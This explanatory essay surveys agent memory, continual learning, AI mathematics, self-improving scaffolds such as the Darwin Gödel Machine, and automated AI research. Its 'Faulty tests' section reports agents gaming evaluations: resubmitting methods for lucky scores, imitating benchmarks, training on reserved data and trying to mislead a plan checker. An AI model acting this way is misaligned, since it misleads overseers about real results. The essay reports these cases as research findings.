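Giving the model a memory of its own 103 million training words lowered its perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss fell from 2.93 to 2.78. More surprisingly, a model trained on 100 million tokens and given a memory of 3 billion reached 13.73, which is better than the 15.17 reached by a model trained on all 3 billion. The memory helped most with names, facts and sentences that nearly repeated something stored in it.

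Brunborg's table in the NanoGPT speedrun matched short sequences of tokens exactly. A nearest-neighbour memory can also match different wordings, because "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" produce similar lists of numbers. Stored text therefore helps with sentences the model has never seen. But p_memory is zero for any word that did not follow one of the neighbours, so an answer missing from the store has to come from the model.

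### Agents that reuse past cases

Agents store whole attempts at a task instead of single words, and the model adapts the attempts it retrieves. The usual procedure comes from case-based reasoning, which researchers had worked out by the early 1990s. The system retrieves a similar past case, adjusts its solution, judges the result and stores the new case.

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to an agent that answers questions by searching the web. Each case records a task, the agent's plan and whether the plan worked. The chance that the agent takes an action is the average of the model's chances of taking it after reading each stored case, weighted by the chance of retrieving that case. The nearest-neighbour model uses the same kind of weighted average. In one version, a small extra network learns from past successes and failures which cases are worth retrieving.

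The researchers filled the memory with attempts at questions from four collections, then tested the agent on three others. The memory raised the agent's scores by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points. The new questions differed in style but still required facts that an agent could find online, so they were new instances of a familiar kind of problem.

Another result in the same paper fits its argument less well. Over five rounds of practice, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.4% with the better version of the case memory, and from 78.7% to 84.5% without any case memory. The memory's lead shrank from 1.8 points to 1.0, and most of the improvement must have had some other cause.

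*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores general lessons instead of plans. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes a few short pieces of advice, including warnings from failures. On 684 tasks on simulated websites, the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 40.5% to 48.8%, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. The researchers checked the judge on some tasks and found it was right only 73% of the time, but success rates were similar with simulated judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time.

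The evidence is much weaker where the lessons had to transfer further. On 29 tasks that each involved several websites, Ouyang and colleagues report an average gain of 4.6 points across three models, which amounts to 9 successes in 87 attempts instead of 5. On another benchmark, they tested agents in unfamiliar domains. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36.6% of individual steps right with the lessons, compared with 31.9% without, but it completed only 1.6% of whole tasks, compared with 1.0%.

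Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported a larger gain in *Agentic Context Engineering*. Their system keeps a long "playbook" of entries, each with a count of how often it helped or misled. The model attempts a task in one call, works out what went right or wrong in a second, and drafts small additions in a third. Ordinary code then merges these additions into the playbook. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email, DeepSeek-V3.1's average score rose from 42.4% to 59.4%. It still reached 57.2% when the system never saw the correct answers, because the agent could tell whether its code had run. The test tasks were new, but they belonged to the same simulated world as the practice tasks.

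Later studies have had more mixed results. *XferAgent* (2026) tested several memory methods on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools. With one of its two models, every rival method did worse than no memory. XferAgent's own method, which passes experience from one agent to another, did better, but on programming it raised the number of tasks solved only from 30 to 32 out of 60.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) criticises earlier work for reporting success on single attempts without measuring reliability over repeated trials. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 22% of the time. The second figure matters more to anyone who wants a job done every week.

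### Rules that no model had seen

A new website or question may resemble something in the pretraining text, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent learned from experience or already knew the answer. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with 20 invented text games whose rules are hidden and often perverse. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, while working hard does not. Agents played each game five or ten times in a row with their parameters fixed, so they could improve only through what they carried over from earlier attempts.

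Claude Opus 5 scored about 5 points lower in its last attempts than in its first when it carried nothing over, but 11 points higher when it had complete records of earlier attempts. Kimi K3 improved by 0.3 points without records and by 17 with them. The memory therefore enabled the agents to learn something new.

Half the games also changed their characters, objects or layout between attempts while keeping the same rules. Li and colleagues compared how fast agents improved in these games and in versions that stayed the same. Opus 5 improved a little more slowly when the games changed, by 3.5 points per attempt instead of 4.1, while Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 4.9 to 2.2. Qwen 3.8 Max did not slow down. In the office game, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch. Weaker agents sometimes chose the same menu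 position after the menu had changed.

This is the best evidence here that stored experience can carry over to a situation that looks different. It also suggests that transfer depends on whether the agent has worked out why something succeeded. But the changed games were still new instances of a rule the agent had already met, and no game required it to combine rules from two others.

The best human players scored 84.3 points, compared with 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The human figure uses the best result in each game from among 21 to 30 students, a very demanding standard. The top five students per game averaged 75.1. But the best players tried more varied strategies than the agents, which tended to repeat whatever had partly worked.

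*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to real employment. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five linked assignments in the same job, so that an agent can reuse what it learned earlier about the tools, the files and the client. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These scores understate how often it passed the assignments it attempted, because an agent must pass each one to reach the next. An agent that passed 76% of the assignments it reached would pass about 47% of the total and complete about a quarter of the tasks. The result is therefore roughly what we would expect if the system got neither better nor worse as it went along. If the later assignments are harder, it may have learned more than the scores indicate.

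### How memory fails

A system can fail to find the right case even when its memory contains it. An agent repairing a payroll program may need a fix that it once used in a calendar program, because both programs count one day too many. The two tasks share few words, so a search for similar descriptions will probably miss the earlier fix. People often have the same difficulty with analogies.

Some retrieval failures are unavoidable. Most memory systems represent each document by a single vector, a list of d numbers, and return the documents whose vectors best match the query's. If d is 1, the documents lie on a line, and no query can retrieve the outer two of any three without the middle one. More generally, any d + 2 documents include at least one group that no query can rank above all the others. With 1,024 numbers per document, any 1,026 documents include such a group.

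That group may be one nobody would want, but ordinary requests can fail too. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025), Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and asked questions such as who likes apples, each with two right answers. The best single-vector systems found fewer than 20% of the right answers in their top 100 results, though a simple keyword search did well. The limit applies to single-vector search, and an agent can combine several search methods or try again with other words.

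Copying more of the memory into the context avoids some searching, but models use long contexts less well than short ones. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) gave GPT-3.5 twenty documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. The model was right about 76% of the time when that document came first and 54% when it was in the middle, slightly worse than with no documents. Models have improved greatly since, but the StateBench results from 2026 show that they still lose track of updates in long inputs. Memento worked best with four retrieved cases and did no better with 32.

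Stored lessons can also be wrong. In a game about making gems, an agent using a method called EvoTest tried one combination of ingredients and failed. It then wrote itself a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. Even a correct lesson can do harm when applied to the wrong task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a rule for fixing boundary errors in programs, which a shared memory may later insert into sorting tasks. When Zhang and colleagues removed the correct answers from a financial labelling task, where the agent could not check its own work, their system's accuracy fell to 67.3%, below the plain model's 70.7%.

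Updating the parameters avoids retrieval but brings back an old problem, catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen found that a network that had learned to add one to a number lost this ability when they trained it to add two. A model with only two weights shows why. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned to answer 2 for the input (1, 1) with both weights at 1. If we then train it to answer 3 for the input (1, 0), gradient descent raises w₁ to 3, because only w₁ affects that answer, and the answer for the old input becomes 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have given both answers correctly, but training on the new input alone doesn't change w₂.

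Mixing old examples into the new training solves the problem in this case. Developers can also hold important weights nearly fixed, or add new parameters for each new task. These methods reduce forgetting, but they take extra compute, and each time a large model learned a client's preferences, retraining it on examples of everything it already knew would take an impractical amount. This is one reason so much work on agents leaves the parameters unchanged.

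### Can notes replace learning on the job?

In a June 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that models' inability to learn on the job was a huge problem for AI. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips. They were mediocre and did not improve, whereas human editors had become very good by noticing many small things for themselves. Patel compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then giving written notes to the next. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

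Patel expected that models could learn within a session, but thought a written summary would lose too much of what they had learned. Claude Code would often undo an improvement because the reason for it was missing from the summary. Zhang and colleagues recorded an extreme case. An older memory method rewrote all its notes at every step, and at one step it cut them from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved with no notes.

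But this problem comes from summarizing, and a system can keep the original records instead. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Kimi K3 scored higher with full records than with any method that condensed experience into rules or workflows. Results with Opus 5 were mixed, and it scored higher with EvoTest's evolving instructions than with full records.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but thought the gap was a matter of degree. He said that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning can do the same. He thought current models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but were improving at both. He also thought better learning might well come from building on what models already do within their context. He added that something other than this gap usually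 held agents back in programming.

The experiments since then support this reply for knowledge that someone can write down. Agents with fixed parameters learned the rules of unfamiliar games from their own records in five or ten attempts. But they had clear feedback after every attempt, and none of the experiments tested a skill like an editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy, which is much harder to score or put into words. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032, and he thought the effect would be enormous because a model can pool what all its copies learn.

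### Do models only reuse memorised programs?

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, doubts that a deep learning model can deal with problems that are really new. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes a trained model as a static database. Pretraining fills it with millions of small programs for processing text, and a prompt is an address that retrieves one of them or a blend of several. On this view, success depends on how familiar a problem is, regardless of its complexity. For example, early versions of ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the trick question with equal weights appeared so often in their training data.

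Chollet argues that a network trained by trial and error might need millions of launches to learn where to aim a rocket to reach the moon, while engineers worked out the physics and needed very few. He concludes that scale will not help, because models cannot put together a new program on their own when they face a new situation.

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system solves problems it has not met before. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few examples of a coloured grid before and after some change, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to another grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player must discover both the rules and the goal.

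| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models at launch | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard setup | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, adapted setup | 100% |

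The early scores come from *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), by Chollet and colleagues, and from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), which reported that people could solve every game. Mowshowitz relays the later ones in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both November 2026). The perfect score used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so it is not comparable with the other results. Claude was ahead on the standard setup. The same model's score differed by 30 points between two setups, which suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lay in the scaffold. In Li and colleagues' games, one OpenAI model's best scores similarly rose from 57 to 74 when they moved it from OpenCode, a general coding scaffold, to OpenAI's own scaffold.

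These results contradict the simple form of Chollet's claim. A system that only retrieves and blends old programs should fail on games designed to be unfamiliar, but within eight months systems were no longer failing. Chollet had already conceded in December 2024, when o3 did well on the original ARC-AGI, that it could adapt to tasks it had not met before. He suggested that it did so by searching through possible chains of reasoning. His view could therefore still hold for a model that answers in a single pass. Like the ceiling on tracking shuffled cups, it would then apply to a component and not the whole system.

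A better defence is that the tests have become more familiar. The format is public, and a developer can generate many similar puzzles and train a model on them. After such training, a high score shows that the model can solve new puzzles of a known kind, which is less than Chollet means by adapting to novelty. This objection applies less to Learn2Play Bench, because Li and colleagues designed its games from scratch and published them only in October 2026. Models also learned in these games, but far from perfectly.

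### The mathematics of autumn 2026

An open research problem is a stronger test than a puzzle, because a model cannot have memorised an answer that no one has. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. The conjecture concerns networks in which every link has a rule: once we choose a colour for one end, only one colour is allowed at the other. In some networks we can satisfy nearly all the rules together, and in others hardly any. According to the conjecture, telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding the 300 mutual friends in Fortnow's example.

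The proof matters because it implies that improving on the guarantees of the standard methods is NP-hard for many problems. One such problem is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and under this result, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models only retrieve what they have memorised. It also counts directly against the sceptics' charge that AI mathematics is conceptually stale, though only for one proof. The sceptics had argued that experts could follow the AI proofs at once with ideas they already had,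 whereas great work forces even experts to learn new ones.

Other results are less clear evidence of originality. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 agents had found in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, September 2026). OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but the dispute leaves it unclear whether the idea was new.

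Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) says that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch's report on the release (October 2026) counts solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. With a single prompt, the model had no record of its work on the other problems. The results therefore show little about the case memories that agents use, and much more about what a system can do with the knowledge in its parameters and enough computation to search.

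Whether that counts as originality depends on what we compare it with. In a proof checker such as Lean, every proof is a chain of steps that apply a small set of fixed rules to earlier statements. In that sense all mathematics is recombination, including the best human work. If there are ten sensible choices at each step, a proof of 100 steps is one of 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, and the achievement is finding it. The 2022 contest entry made the same point about Newton. Recombination therefore sets no ceiling on a machine unless there is some reason its search cannot reach the combinations that matter.

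Chollet's reason is that a search guided by familiar patterns will get lost far from anything familiar. The Unique Games proof shows that such a search can get further than he expected, but it doesn't show whether models can invent concepts that make a whole field easier to think about, as the concept of a group did for algebra. A new construction may be useful only in the proof it was built for, and two months is too short to know whether mathematicians will find other uses for this one.

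A more direct test would be to remove a deep subject, such as general relativity, from the training text, then give the trained model one good textbook on it, followed by a set of research problems. A capable graduate student can manage this after some months of confusion. Testing a leading model this way would require a new pretraining run, and removing every trace of the subject from the text would be hard.

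## How far can AI systems improve their own programs?

An agent that stores thousands of old solutions may still use the same program to search for the next one. A self-programming system can change its search program or the program that trains its successor. Reports of AI that "improves itself" lump together four kinds of change, and only some of them make the next change easier.

| What the system changes | Example | Does this make the next change easier? |
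|---|---|---|
| An ordinary program | A faster route planner for a delivery company | No, unless the system itself depends on the program |
| Its own scaffold | A more precise tool for editing files | Yes, but the same model still has to use it |
| The code or data that train its successor | A training program that needs less compute | Yes, once someone has trained the successor |
| Its own parameters | Practice on problems with answers it can check | Only if the practice improves the skill of making changes |

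A system can improve a great deal through practice while its learning program stays the same. In 2017 DeepMind trained networks to play Go and chess against themselves until they were better than any human. Every improvement gave a network a stronger opponent to learn from. But people had designed the learning algorithm, and it never changed, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents*. Getting better at Go doesn't make a network better at designing learning algorithms, whereas a system that gets better at programming can apply that skill to its own code.

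### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. It has two parts, one that works on its task and one that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its surroundings, and its goal. The goal is usually the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life, at time T:

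u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The searcher produces pairs of possible rewrites and attempted proofs. When it proves that making a rewrite now would give a higher u than leaving the code as it is, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching for other rewrites, so the proof has to show that making this rewrite now is better than continuing the search. For this reason Schmidhuber calls every such change globally optimal, given the axioms. The machine doesn't need to know the exact value of u. For example, if a subroutine will run for years, it may be easy to prove that doubling its speed is worth a few seconds of editing.

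Other proofs are much harder to find. The searcher tries every possible proof-writing program and gives longer ones less time. If the language has ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time, so a proof that the program could write in one second would take about three trillion years to appear. Schmidhuber's theorem about the search's speed treats this factor as a constant because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task. The machine might reduce the factor by first finding short proofs for changes that speed up its searcher. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some useful changes have no proof, though Schmidhuber replies that people could do little about those either.

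Better provers would help the machine search for proofs, and AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026. But the machine also needs a precise statement to prove. To show that a new tool will help a programming agent, it would need axioms about how a language model responds to the tool and which tasks people will bring. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a testing tool that suits one setup but confuses the agent in another. Nobody knows how to write axioms that would predict this, so builders of practical systems try a change and measure the result.

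### A small model that rewrote its own code

In *Self-Programming Artificial Intelligence Using Code-Generating Language Models*, Sheng and Padmanabhan (2022) presented what they called the first practical self-programming AI. The 2022 contest entry relied on this paper for its prediction that models would soon optimise their own source code.

The model was a small transformer with two layers for reading text and two for writing it. Its training examples came in pairs: a few lines of code that define a transformer, and the same lines after one random change. The change added or removed a layer or an attention head, or made one part of the layers up to 50% wider or narrower. In one pair, a width of 1,024 became 1,331. The model learned from these pairs to write valid variations on such code. Sheng and Padmanabhan then gave it its own code and repeated the following steps ten times:

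1. The model writes eight variations on its code.
2. The system runs each one, discards any that fail, and briefly trains the networks that the others define on 1,024 examples.
3. The variation with the lowest average loss becomes the new code, unless the old code did better.
4. The system trains the network that this code defines, and that network writes the next eight variations.

The procedure resembles a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, but it keeps only one candidate each round and never combines two. Later versions of the model tended to reach a lower loss than earlier ones.

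In a second experiment, the model designed other networks to recognise images, starting from one with a single hidden layer of 16 units. Accuracy rose from about 92% to 98% on handwritten digits, from 70% to 87% on handwritten digits and letters, and from 20% to 70% on small photographs of ten kinds of object. The best networks of the time were still about 1.5 percentage points better on the digits, 10 points better on the digits and letters, and far better on the photographs. Most of the gain came from adding convolutional layers, which detect the same pattern anywhere in an image. Engineers had already used these layers for image recognition for decades.

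A commenter on the contest entry objected that these changes were trivial. The system could add or resize layers of a known type, the commenter argued, but breakthroughs have come from new designs such as the transformer, which it could never have produced. The objection is fair and applies even more to the first experiment, where the model changed only four numbers in its own code. The training examples covered at most about 4.1 million combinations of those numbers, one of which must be the best. *The future of deep learning*, François Chollet's 2017 post on the Keras Blog, had already described automatic tuning of the number and size of layers as common practice and the most basic kind of automated machine learning.

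The changes in the model's training examples were also random, so the model could not learn from them which changes help. A short program that altered one number at random would have produced much the same candidates. All the improvement came from testing and selecting candidates, so a better version of the model was hardly any better at choosing the next change.

### Chollet's prediction about programming

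In his other Keras essay of 2017, Chollet claimed that no amount of data would let a deep learning model turn a product description into a codebase, because a network can only apply a chain of smooth transformations to its input and most programs can't be expressed that way. He added that even learning to sort a list was extremely hard for a network.

He did expect machines to write programs eventually, but by searching for networks that contain loops and other programming elements. He expected this to be "far more tractable and useful than directly generating source code". Generating source code directly turned out to work very well. A network that writes a sorting program doesn't have to sort anything itself, because the computer running the program does the sorting.

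By 2026 coding agents could turn plain descriptions into working code. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 to carry out AI experiments. A person or another model described each experiment in general terms, without code, and the agent wrote the program, ran it and reported the results.

An experiment needs a much smaller program than most commercial products do, and the agent also had code that scored its results. So this is better evidence that agents can turn a description into working code than that they can build a large product from one. Still, Chollet was wrong to say that programming as a whole was out of reach.

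### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which combines proposing, testing and selecting with much stronger language models than Sheng and Padmanabhan had. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user describes the problem, supplies a first program, typically a naive one, and normally also provides an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, language models rewrite some of the better ones, and the evaluator's scores determine which programs the models work on next.

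According to *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*, AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on about 75% of a set of mathematical problems and beat them on 20%. One new result concerned how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions. Such results do not change AlphaEvolve itself. Google also used it on the programs that run its data centres, where better task scheduling recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, according to Google Cloud.

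AlphaEvolve also worked on the software that trains Gemini, the family of models it uses. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made one heavily used routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gains from speeding up a single routine are limited by how much of the total time it takes. A routine that becomes 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of its own running time, so this one must have taken up about 5% of training time. Any saving beyond that 5% would have to come from other parts of the program. The work also took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort, which may matter more than the 1% saving.

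People, not AlphaEvolve, chose the problems and wrote the tests, and they found this hard. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and the scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. The loop also needs a lot of computing power, but it does not require proprietary models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that can run on open-weight models and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

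### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine to change its own scaffold. Like the Gödel machine, it is meant to rewrite itself, but it uses benchmark scores instead of proofs to evaluate changes. It started with one programming agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files.

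In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent then tries ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and tries 50 more.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark, Polyglot. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing and replacing only part of a file. They had also started to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon tapered off, so the improved agents were better at improving agents.

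Keeping the archive also mattered. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only the best version so far would have dropped those two ancestors.

The same scaffold helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23% and 33%, so a good scaffold helps some models much more than others.

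One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced roughly six new agents a day, and the model fees were high. The language model, the benchmark and the rules for choosing parent agents stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues imagine a version that rewrites its own training program, but they left that for later work because training a new model takes so much compute.

Several groups have since changed parts of this design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well all their descendants perform, because an agent with a mediocre score may have strong descendants. Live-SWE-Agent improves its tools while working on a task. Both appear in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

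The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, handwritten procedure to turn an agent's test results into instructions about what to improve. *Hyperagents*, whose latest version is from November 2026, describes agents that can rewrite this procedure too. On Polyglot, their scores rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original system's. Their advantage appeared on other tasks, which the handwritten procedure didn't fit. Their accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from zero to 71%, but this exaggerates the gain, because the first agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. A version of the original system that people had adapted to the task reached 59%, and the difference from 71% could be due to chance.

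Another experiment tested whether one improvement makes the next easier. The researchers took hyperagents that had developed on tasks involving research papers and simulated robots, froze their improvers (the parts that make improvements), and had these build agents for a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Over 50 rounds, the original improver typically produced no gains, while the developed ones produced substantial gains. The developed improvers had added a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked, and these were also useful in the new job.

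This is the best evidence so far that a system can get better at improving itself. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show that improvement speeds up or continues without limit. They chose the tasks and the tests, and every agent used the same frozen language models. A better scaffold can get more out of a model, but at some point the model has to improve too.

### AI systems as researchers

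Training a leading model eighty times to see which version is best would be too expensive for anyone, so researchers try ideas in small experiments first. Much of their skill lies in choosing which experiments to run, because good choices lead to more progress with the same chips. *TastyBench* distinguishes strategic taste (choosing a good problem) from tactical taste (choosing a good way to attack it).

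Jaffe and Sherburn measured the tactical kind on eight unpublished AI research tasks, in areas such as selecting pretraining data and training language models. The model being tested describes an experiment, and their coding agent runs it on one H100 chip. The model then reads the results and chooses the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of computing. To set a standard, 24 experts worked under the same rules with the same coding agent. The best of at least two attempts on each task counted.

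Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best experts. At that rate, the model would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took an expert all 40 hours. Results varied widely between tasks, so the plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37 times. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But their final scores after all 40 hours, relative to the experts' scores, doubled only every 14.6 months, and this growth did not speed up. Recent models have therefore become much faster at reaching good results, but have improved more slowly at finding better ones.

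Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model compare 540 of the submissions with the published literature. Most tuned a known recipe or combined known methods, and none contained a newly invented part. About 1,600 other experiments from the best runs contained no inventions either. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified a known method. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for either group to invent something that works, so these results don't necessarily show a ceiling on originality.

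In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI systems a larger share of the work. Teams of five agents, all using Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or agreeing with a user's false belief, in small open models. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained a model for about 30 minutes and shared its score with the other four. The teams worked this way for up to two days.

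The score combined three to five tests by multiplying the results and taking a root, so a method that removed all of the problem on one test but none on another would score zero. Agents therefore could not do well by concentrating on a single test. For all ten kinds of behaviour, the leading method worked on a test that the agents had never seen. Selected methods also helped models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

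The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. Each person had up to eight hours to write down one idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. But when agents started from a human idea and could revise it, they did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

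In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 examples. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a model training its successor, but it improved the successor's behaviour rather than its abilities.

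### Faulty tests

Each of these loops depends on its test, because selection favours whatever raises the score. Suppose an evaluator runs a program on 50 inputs and counts the right answers. A program that recognises those inputs and prints stored answers would get a perfect score but be useless on any others. A person might notice and start again, but an automatic loop would keep the program and build the next version on it.

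A loop can appear to make progress by chance alone. If the score of one unchanged method varies with a standard deviation of three points, the best of 150 runs will be about eight points above the average. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents exploited this. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Some of the 39 involved more than one kind of cheating. In 26, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. In ten, it had made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the program that checked its plans. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

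Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the final submissions of the best models. In other submissions, the most common kind of cheating was training on data that the rules reserved for checking progress. These low rates come from teams that put a lot of work into hidden tests, monitors and careful instructions, so a carelessly built loop would probably lead to more cheating. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

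Much real research has no ready-made test. To measure the effect of this, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks and gave the model only a general description of the goal. Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance, and the comparison with the experts is harsh because they could see their scores. Both models tried to replace the missing test with their own. Opus 5 often built one from public data that resembled what it expected. Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

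### Judging research

When nobody can measure success, researchers have to rely on judgement, for example to decide which proposal deserves months of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared the judgement of models and people on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

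People found the task hard too. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements, then kept only the choices the researchers felt sure about and the pairs with clearly different scores. Agreement on these easier cases was 77%.

The model's result is also uncertain. It agreed with the experts on about 55 of the 92 pairs, and guessing would match them on 46, give or take about five. It agreed on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, but on only about four of the 18 in which both answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers its question.

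Skill at other work doesn't seem to carry over to this test. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. However, *TASTE* only compares models' judgments with those of experts. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so a model that disagreed with the experts may sometimes have been right.

### How much of the research cycle do AI systems now do?

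In August 2025 automated AI research still seemed far away. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, written around the launch of GPT-5, quoted Ege Erdil of the start-up Mechanize as saying that models were very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering on their own. In METR's tests of research engineering, models did better than people for the first two hours but then fell behind.

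Models can now keep improving their results for much longer. In Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments, only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their result after the first 30 of 40 hours, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. Once a person has chosen a problem and supplied a good test, AI systems can do most of the remaining work on small experiments: reading the literature, proposing a method, programming it and deciding what to try next. They do this faster and more cheaply than experts, and sometimes better.

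AI systems are weaker at interpreting results. The best human experts measured how much a score varied from one run to the next and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to build on a lucky result. It often put several training runs into one experiment and rarely gave up on an idea partway through.

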